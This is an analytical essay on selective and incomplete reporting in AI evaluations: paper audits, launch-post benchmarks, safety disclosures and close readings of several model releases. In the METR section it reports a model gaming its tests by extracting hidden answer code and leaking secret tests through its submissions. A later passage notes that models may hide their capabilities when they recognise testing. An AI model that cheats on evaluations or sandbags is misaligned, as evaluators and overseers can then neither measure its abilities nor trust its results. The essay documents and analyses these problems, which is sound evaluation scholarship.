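Few AI evaluations have a registered plan or standard score to check them against, so researchers have instead counted what papers and companies disclose.

### An audit of 18,574 papers

For *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a research catalogue, for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 that mentioned terms such as "LLM" (large language model) or "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 records they found, they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on a practical task and gave a numerical result. Medicine was the largest field, and others included coding, law and education.

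There were too many papers for people to read, so a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, selected and coded them, working mainly from titles and abstracts. It recorded which models each paper tested, which settings the paper reported, and whether the conclusion was about those models or about AI in general. It also searched the full text of 4,766 papers for the date of testing and the settings.

DeepSeek labelled about 42% of the abstracts as drawing a conclusion about AI in general. Two human coders also labelled a small sample, in which DeepSeek missed about a quarter of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the other abstracts. Correcting for both errors raises the estimate to 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 47% to 58%. The coders didn't always agree, and using only one coder's labels would have given 50% or 59%, depending on the coder. General conclusions also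 seem to be getting more common. In the hand-labelled sample, they appeared in 42% of abstracts from 2022 to 2024 and 60% of those from 2025 and 2026.

A general conclusion is sometimes justified. Testing ten of the best models gives better grounds for one than testing a single weak model, but the audit counts both cases the same way.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far the tested models lagged with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

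This figure depends heavily on assumed testing dates. Only 18% of the full texts say when the testing happened, so for most papers the audit assumes it was 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.8 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.8. For the 746 papers with a known date and a usable score, the median gap was only 3.5 points, though these papers may be unusual, since authors who report the date may also be more careful about which model they test. Still, the evidence that the typical paper is behind is much stronger than the evidence that it is about a generation behind.

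### Missing settings and outdated impressions

Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Testers can often switch it on or off, which can change the score considerably. Among papers on models with this feature, 23 of 1,044 abstracts (2.2%) and 111 of 524 full texts (21.2%) report whether it was on. The full-text figure matters more, because an abstract has little room for settings.

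| Information | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| How the testers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% |
| When the testing took place | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

Leading journals may do better on some of these points. *Frontier Lag* cites an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in highly ranked journals. The audit found that 51% of the papers gave the date of testing, but only 6% reported whether the model had web access.

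Abstracts that leave out these details can make current AI systems look weaker than they are. Suppose researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, on written medical cases with no tools or web access, and it does badly. They conclude in their abstract that "language models fail at diagnosis", and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at diagnosis". A doctor who sees the headline two years later will probably think of the products then on sale, which the researchers didn't test.

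Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how large the effect could be with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. They estimate that nine downgrades to the model and its settings would reduce the score from 80.8%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also involves a change of model. The other six are estimates from related tests. The researchers multiply the steps together as if they were independent, which they admit is a simplification. The calculation shows how several small downgrades could add up, but it doesn't measure how far a typical paper understates what AI can do. The audit didn't repeat any paper's experiment with a better model.

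General conclusions can also lead readers to overestimate other products. A school that reads "AI shows promise in tutoring" may buy a product much weaker than the one in the study.

The audit did not find that papers with negative conclusions tested models further from the frontier than papers with positive ones. The gap to the frontier was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. There is therefore no sign here that outdated models were behind the pessimistic findings, or that sceptical researchers choose weak models to get the result they want, although the coding of positive and negative conclusions was less reliable than planned.

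### How the audit followed its own plan

Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their hypotheses and main measures. They say they chose their tests before looking at the data, but the timestamp they cite shows only that the plan came before the paper's public draft.

They also list how they departed from the plan. They replaced the language model they had chosen for the coding with DeepSeek, partly because it was cheaper. They added the full-text search later, so the 21.2% figure, unlike the 2.2% figure, wasn't part of the original plan. When the human coders disagreed, a language model directed by one of them settled the disagreement, instead of the independent reviewer specified in the plan. They were also supposed to stop if the coders agreed too rarely about which model a paper had mainly tested, but they continued because an early check wrongly suggested that agreement was high enough.

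Of the disclosed changes, the use of a language model as referee is probably the most serious for the 52.5% estimate, because that estimate depends on the hand-labelled sample.

The preregistered plan named three hypotheses to confirm, but two were very easy to pass. One was that the median gap would be above zero, which was almost inevitable because few papers can test a model better than the best one available. Another looked at how far a model trailed a better one from the same family, but included only papers where a better one existed. The researchers acknowledge both problems. The third hypothesis, about negative conclusions, failed, and preregistration kept that failure on record.

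The paper's abstract also differs from its body. The body describes the "compound failure rate" as the headline measure. This is the share of papers that tested a model well behind the frontier, had a weakness in their settings or in how they reported them, and drew a general conclusion without comparing the model with people. The rate was 8.9% in fields where a comparison with people is normally expected and 4.4% across all fields. Under a looser definition that the plan also included, it was 36.8% in the original fields.

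The abstract gives none of these figures and doesn't mention the failed hypothesis. It leads with the 10.45-point gap and includes the 52.5%, which is more striking than 8.9%. Lack of space could explain the omissions, and the abstract does report the much smaller 3.5-point gap for papers with known dates. But someone who read only the abstract wouldn't know what the researchers had called their headline result.

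Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that the search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject categories they checked.

### Benchmarks in launch announcements

Companies have more freedom than academics to choose what they publish. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and four Chinese companies.

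The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (39%) in only one release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. Someone comparing new models from two developers would therefore often find few benchmarks that both had reported.

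As 2025 went on, companies' announcements included fewer tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and more tests of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. About 28% of the benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025 were published that year.

Much of this turnover could be harmless. Developers may have dropped tests that had become too easy, such as MMLU, and a benchmark published in December has little time to appear in a second release. The sample also includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need different tests from a chatbot, so the 63% probably overstates how hard it is to compare similar models.

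Technical progress less easily explains why companies label the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to test coding, but only 54% of the releases that used it presented it as a coding test. Others put it under "reasoning" or agent skills, and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". Relabeling a benchmark lets a company change what a score appears to show without changing the test or the score.

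Companies had created or helped to create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. They also seem undeterred by evidence of errors in a test. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the mentions of this test in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

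None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues excluded model cards, where developers usually report such results, so the finding reflects how prominently developers present safety results, not how much safety testing they did.

Baack and colleagues conclude that companies now use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices". The changing labels support this, but the counts can't show that companies dropped tests because of bad scores. The data cover one year and don't include the scores that companies left out.

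### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked specifically for safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express gives its main findings:

| Published information | Releases |
|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model | 31 (3.6%) |
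| Such a result at or before launch | 9 (1.1%) |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 (94.9%) |

The nine releases in the second row are also in the first. That leaves 13 releases outside the table, which presumably had some safety information but no result specific enough to count.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for a number or substantive finding about, for example, harmful answers, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company had trained or tested its model for safety didn't count. DeepSeek's description of its safety evaluations and simulated attacks, for instance, doesn't include results for any particular model.

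SemiAnalysis didn't apply a result for a company's main model to its other sizes or versions, which makes sense because a smaller version may behave differently. But the percentage then depends on how a company divides up its releases. A company that publishes a thorough safety report only on its largest model scores 10% if it releases the model in ten sizes, and 100% if it releases only the largest. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, since companies name and count versions differently. The 857 also include 116 research models, which may have had few users.

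According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This may be the more useful finding, because variation in minor releases matters less when looking at the most capable models.

SemiAnalysis also cautioned that failing to find a published result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. Some testing happens outside the companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes tests by a Chinese state-affiliated institute that found high risks in Chinese models, but the institute didn't name the models in most of the results it published. Readers can't match results for unnamed models to specific releases, so those results wouldn't fill any gaps in SemiAnalysis's count.

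### Comparisons with US developers

The SemiAnalysis report has no comparable figures for US companies. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some major launches. That suggests their flagship models would do better, but a fair comparison would also need to count their smaller models and minor updates, and apply the same rule about results at launch.

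The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models and business practices. The average score recently fell from 58 to 40, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index report for 2026, which *Frontier Lag* cites. This suggests that disclosure is getting worse, but the average could also have fallen because the index added companies that are less open or asked harder questions. The score is only indirect evidence about selective reporting, because a company could lose points for keeping its training data secret while publishing every safety result.

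### Why missing results don't prove selection

To tell whether a company hides bad results, one needs to know how often it publishes good ones and how often it publishes bad ones. Two invented developers each run 32 safety tests and publish 24 of the results:

| Results | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good, published | 18 | 18 |
| Bad, published | 6 | 6 |
| Good, unpublished | 6 | 0 |
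| Bad, unpublished | 2 | 8 |

Developer A publishes 75% of its good results and 75% of its bad ones, so its report gives a fair picture. Developer B publishes all of its good results but only 43% of its bad ones, so its model did well on 56% of all the tests but 75% of the published ones. Outsiders see the same 24 results from both companies, so they can't tell which one is being selective. Without a list of the tests, they also don't know that each company left out eight results.

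This is the missing-denominator problem. Chan and colleagues avoided it in their study of Danish trials because the protocols listed the planned outcomes.

How much a company discloses doesn't show whether it reports selectively. A company that never publishes safety results withholds the good ones along with the bad, while one with a 200-page system card may have left out the single test that went badly. SemiAnalysis's 3.6% therefore shows how little outsiders can check, but it isn't an estimate of how often Chinese companies suppress bad results.

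Independent testing can provide some of the results that developers don't publish. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, tested how easily attackers could hijack GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, while it was working as an agent. CAISI reported that Z.ai had published no results on this kind of security. CAISI's tests don't show whether Z.ai had run similar tests and withheld unfavorable results.

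A more direct check is possible for public benchmarks. Baack and colleagues have released their data, so researchers could list the tests that a company highlighted for one model and dropped for the next, then run them on the newer model to see whether it did worse on them than on the tests the company kept. If newer models consistently did worse on the dropped tests, that would be good evidence of selection, although it couldn't show what the company knew when it wrote the announcement. The method wouldn't work for private tests, or for tests that require a version of the model without safeguards, since companies seldom give outsiders those versions.

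## AI releases read from headline to full results

To see how a particular headline figure came about, one has to trace it to the release's fullest published results, because counts of what companies disclose can't show this. The four cases here involve a leaderboard, a benchmark, an outside evaluator's measurement and a safety verdict.

### Private entries on a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head contests. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

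The Arena leaderboard shows one score per model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Arena let a small group of favoured developers test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. The Bradley-Terry method used to calculate the scores assumes an unbiased sample of results, and publishing only the best one breaks that assumption. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own private variants in the real Arena and found that extra entries could give a developer an advantage even when the models were identical.

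Luck probably explains only a small part of those 100 points. If each variant gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of its score is about 6 points, so the best of ten equally good variants would score about 10 points too high. Most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, and a developer who releases the best of ten does have a better product. The score becomes seriously misleading if the public gets a different version from the one voters liked.

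According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing results for its Llama 4 models from an internal build instead of the public one, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged them. Meta's announcement did describe its entry on the Arena, LMArena's site for ranking models by user votes, as an experimental chat version. That entry ranked second, while the version people could download ranked about 32nd when the Arena added it. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to please voters.

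LMArena rejected the wider charge of unfairness, arguing that developers aren't wronged when others submit more models for testing. That is reasonable if every developer knows about private testing and has the same access to it, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the testing as undisclosed and the access as unequal.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its new model, opens by saying that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The results table further down also lists scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

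A footnote to the 99.9% score says that OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance". The footnote doesn't say which harness produced the other two scores.

ARC Prize, the foundation that built the benchmark, published a fuller account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, on the same day. Its first sentence gives both of Astra's scores, 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing memory. It also gives the score at every level of reasoning effort.

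| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's launch table uses each model's best score at any effort level. With the Provider Adapter, scores differ by only about 3 points across effort levels. The harness makes a much larger difference, as Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

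OpenAI had explained why five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output text.

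This is a good argument for the adapter. The two settings are the ones OpenAI uses in its own products, and other developers can switch them on. ARC Prize accepts that performance with a provider's own tools is worth examining, though it keeps the Standard harness for comparing companies. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results from the two harnesses.

By publishing the argument in July, OpenAI also stated its preferred conditions before it announced Astra's score. That is better than revealing them along with a record result. It is still weaker than preregistration, because OpenAI developed the argument after seeing Sol's low scores, and outsiders don't know whether it had already tried Astra on the games.

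The comparison with Sol is harder to defend. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW noted when it corrected its launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, about 8 times Sol's score. That is still a large improvement, but the launch table makes the gap look like nearly 13 times. OpenAI's own July experiment suggests that Sol would have done much better under Astra's conditions. Claude Opus 5 might have too, since TNW mentions that a harness built by Nvidia took it from 30.2% to clearing every level.

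The two organisations also drew different conclusions in public. OpenAI quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, but it measured this with the Provider Adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention. In its own report, ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

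Journalists could choose either score for their headlines. Buntz (2026) led with the lower one and mentioned the adapter in the same headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

### The rest of the Astra table

OpenAI also called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". The coding table in the same post has six rows:

| Coding test | Astra | Best other model listed |
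|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index v1.4 | 67.0 | 68.1 |

Astra leads in three rows and trails slightly in the other three. Its largest lead is on OpenAI's own private test. "Among the best" would have been a fairer summary, though readers can see that from the table. The last row has no score for Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, ranks Fable 5.1 first with 70. OpenAI may have left the cell blank because that score didn't exist yet, so the blank alone doesn't show that it avoided a bad comparison.

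According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five metrics had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%.

TNW concludes that the changes mostly favoured Astra, but its examples don't clearly support this. The increase for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller, and two of Anthropic's scores on a health benchmark also went up.

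OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. That variation could explain some of the edits, though hardly a drop of nearly ten points. Readers can also learn very little from most of the narrow leads and deficits in the coding table because of it. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told *Fortune* that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

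### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, faced a similar choice of figures when it evaluated Sol before Astra came out. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol's result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests.

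| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful for estimating a high time horizon. The remaining data fit time horizons anywhere from under two working days to more than five working years.

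METR put all three estimates of Sol's horizon in its summary and said that none was a robust measurement of what the model could do. It could have reported only the 11.3 hours without breaking its usual method. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes that figure as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. A company could have chosen the same figure to reassure a regulator, or announced a horizon of nearly seven working weeks to sell the model.

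METR showed every reading and was left without a usable measurement, but it still had to judge the risk. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly ahead of the best existing models in software and research, and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is therefore less independent of OpenAI than one based on METR's own tests would have been.

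METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. In a footnote, METR says both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that the review didn't change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. This disclosure matters as much as the three estimates, because without it readers can't tell whether the report would have been published if its findings had been worse.

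### A verdict on chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, in June 2026. Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available to a small number of approved partners. Anthropic judges chemical and biological risk against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

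A reader can follow the verdict through three layers: the launch post, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the card's body.

| | Launch post (main text) | Executive summary | Body of the system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Substantial risk" of helping malicious actors | Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers | It can probably speed up expert teams and raise their chances of success |
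| CB-2 verdict | Not mentioned | Not reached, but much less clearly than for earlier models | Not reached, but "near the border" |
| Evidence of danger | A test on virus shells | No individual tests | The virus-shell test, a planning exercise and expert assessments |
| Reasons for staying below CB-2 | None | None | Weak ideas, poor strategic judgement |

The verdict is no more reassuring in the launch post and executive summary than in the full results. In the launch post, Anthropic warned customers that it was no longer sure its existing biology safeguards were enough, and said Fable 5 would hand most biology and chemistry questions to an older model. The executive summary keeps the most important qualification. Someone who read only these two would miss much of the evidence, but would not conclude that Anthropic had found the model harmless.

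The planning exercise is the strongest evidence for CB-2 that they would miss. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Three of the biologists had expertise in plant disease or something close to it, and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

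With so few teams, this result is weak evidence. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far the specialists would have outperformed the generalists without it. Still, specialists should have had an advantage on their own subject, and the result suggests the model may have removed it.

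### Novel ideas in one document, few in the other

Anthropic's launch post and system card for Mythos 5 differ on whether the model has good scientific ideas. In the post, Anthropic calls it the company's first model to "consistently produce novel, compelling scientific hypotheses". In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology ideas to those of its Opus models about 80% of the time, and another laboratory's work supported one of Mythos's ideas. In the system card, Anthropic lists weak open-ended ideation among the main reasons for keeping the model below CB-2 and reports that the model "rarely produced approaches reviewers considered genuinely novel".

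Both statements could be true. The 80% comes from a comparison with weaker models, so it doesn't measure how original the ideas were by expert standards. The subjects also differed, and some of the safety testers used an earlier version of the model. But the launch post promotes the model's originality, while the system card cites a lack of it as reassuring. The card's discussion of the evidence on CB-2 doesn't mention the hypothesis test or explain why its result shouldn't count, so a reader would need both documents to notice the tension.

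The card's summary also differed from its body on the risk from misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The summary first described this risk as "low", while the body called it "very low", so the summary made the model look slightly worse. Anthropic corrected the summary 16 days after publication and recorded the correction in a changelog at the front. When discussing revised scores, Chen asked for an explanation of what changed, and the changelog provides one.

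Qualifications can also disappear when other people retell a verdict. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic believes the model can't substitute for human expertise in developing such weapons. Anthropic had written that the model couldn't replace *most* kinds of world-class expertise and that replacement might now be possible in a few areas.

### How a threshold leaves room for discretion

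That difference between "most" and "a few" is central to the CB-2 verdict. The threshold refers to the scarce expertise that currently limits the development of new weapons, but designing and using one takes many skills. Mythos 5 may already have crossed the threshold if replacing experts in a few of those skills is enough, but it is still some way short if it has to replace them in nearly all. Anthropic's definition doesn't specify how much replacement is enough, so somebody has to decide that after the results are in.

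The tests don't settle it either. Anthropic set a numerical mark for "notable capability" on some of them, and Mythos 5 passed several:

- On the virus-shell test, it had to beat a specialised protein model using reasoning alone, and did.
- On a test of designing and analysing RNA sequences, it had to beat 75% of the human participants, and did so on both measures.

Anthropic calls success on such tests "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous skill, so failing one could help rule the danger out, but passing all of them doesn't establish it. The decision then depends on human-run exercises and how much weight Anthropic gives their results. It gave them less weight partly because AI systems tend to do worse in real work than in tests, and partly because getting the best science out of a model still takes expert users. Both arguments are plausible, but they would apply to almost any impressive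 test result, so they could also justify judging a stronger model to be below the threshold.

The burden of proof seems to differ between the thresholds too. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities unless there is compelling evidence that it doesn't, but accepted that the model fell short of CB-2 despite strong evidence to the contrary.

None of this shows that Anthropic reached the wrong verdict or wanted a particular one. Experts would probably judge less well if a formula made them give a small planning exercise and a virus-shell test equal weight. A single study can offer several outcomes to choose from, as OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study did, and having several studies adds the choice of how to combine them. An evaluator could limit that choice by writing down beforehand which results would put a model over the threshold, even if it could still overrule the plan by explaining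 why.

Anthropic did limit its choices in one smaller way. It found that two new measures on the RNA test separated recent models better than the two it had reported before. It published all four, but used only the old ones to decide whether the model had passed the threshold and treated the new ones as background, as a clinical trial should treat an outcome added late.

In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its next model, Mythos 5.1, also had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. An outside review by MCNAIR noted how much this judgment depended on evaluations run by people. Such evaluations are expensive to repeat, and a different panel of experts might score the same plans differently, so it is hard to tell from the results how close each new model is to CB-2.

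### A general complaint about evaluation reports

A year before the Mythos 5 card, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers seldom explained how they got from their results to their conclusions. His clearest example is OpenAI's biology testing of o3. The company reported four tests. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and on the fourth it scored close to the highest level the test could usefully measure. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, but didn't explain how it knew that o3 hadn't reached that point. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave pass marks for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the marks meant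 or which tests mattered to the decision.

Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation was making models look less capable than they were:

- Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the model before it.
- Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research went from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it allowed for several attempts.
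- Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, and the result on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%.

These gaps are large, but Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked the examples because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. Anthropic had also warned that its figure wasn't directly comparable with METR's. The examples show how much elicitation can matter, but they don't establish how much the average score understates a model's capabilities.

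One commenter on the post partly defended the companies, arguing that very high pass marks make sense because tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. The commenter still thought that Anthropic should explain its reasoning. Anthropic made a similar argument about tests a year later, when it gave less weight to Mythos 5's results. Stein-Perlman was unsure how much difference better reports would make, because he doubted that test results changed many of the companies' decisions.

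He had asked companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. The Mythos 5 card explains how its results were interpreted much better than the 2025 reports he described. It sets out the strongest evidence on both sides of the CB-2 verdict and identifies the weaknesses that decided it. It implies that better ideas and judgement would matter to the verdict, but doesn't name a result that would have put the model over the threshold.

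A 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that tests of whether models have harmful aims are less reliable than system cards suggest, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and could deliberately hide what it can do. Publishing every result wouldn't solve this, since the results could be wrong.

### What notable cases leave out

Reading one release closely can show how a misleading impression arises, which counting missing benchmarks can't. In the Astra documents, a reader can trace the 99.9% score from a labelled row in ARC Prize's table to a launch table, where it sits next to a score from a different harness, and then into the news. The documents don't show why this happened. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how PaLM, an earlier Google model, looked better in its press release than most users would have found it. The article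 also points out that exaggeration isn't always deliberate, because measuring a model's performance is difficult.

Close readings can't show how common the problem is, because people choose which releases to read closely. Astra's score attracted attention because it was a record and ARC Prize had published a second figure to compare it with. A company that releases only one figure gives critics much less to check, so the releases that look worst may come from companies that disclose more.

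If 2% of the 139 releases in Baack and colleagues' sample had a seriously misleading headline, there would be about three cases, enough for critics to discuss all year. If half did, there would be about 70, but critics might still write about only the three most striking, and people who followed the news would get much the same impression. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would have to draw releases at random and compare each headline with the full results, using rules written in advance.

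## Two trials of AI help in biology, with and without a named primary outcome

A headline is easier to check when researchers name their primary outcome before seeing any results, as two uplift studies in biology show. OpenAI published one in January 2024 without naming a primary outcome. Active Site, a research nonprofit, registered a primary outcome before its trial began and published the study in February 2026. Both studies compared people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet.

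### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, its most powerful model at the time. The experts' version answered dangerous questions directly, while the students' version kept its usual safeguards.

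OpenAI asked all participants to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on a 10-point scale, without knowing which came from participants with access to GPT-4. OpenAI also timed each task and asked participants how hard they found it. With five measures, five tasks and two groups, 50 comparisons were possible.

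With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, experts scored 0.82 points higher and students 0.41. The other three measures showed no clear difference. OpenAI said near the top of its report that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and added in its summary that the effects weren't large enough to be statistically significant.

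That conclusion depends on a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to the accuracy results that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, since it would then have made no correction.

The footnote is hard to evaluate. OpenAI gives no p-value for total accuracy and doesn't say how many tests it corrected for, or whether the footnote refers to the experts, the students or all participants. If it corrected for all 50 comparisons, each one needed a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI also used one-sided t-tests, which test only for improvement. When a result goes in the expected direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, so a difference that only just passed OpenAI's test would have failed the more common two-sided test.

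### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI shouldn't have corrected for multiple comparisons at all. The correction is meant for cases where a researcher tries many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports the one that works. Marcus thought this study had an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of total accuracy would be enough to check it. OpenAI had admitted that this test gave a significant result. He guessed that the mistake was accidental, but said it had led the company to underreport a danger.

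OpenAI's text partly supports him. It lists accuracy first among its measures, and accuracy is the only measure it mentions when it states its finding at the top of the report. OpenAI also wrote that in tests of model risk, missing a real danger is "potentially much more costly" than raising a false alarm. But it based its verdict on a correction that makes false alarms rarer and missed dangers more common. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test detects a large effect (0.8 standard deviations) about 87% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about a third of the time at 0.001.

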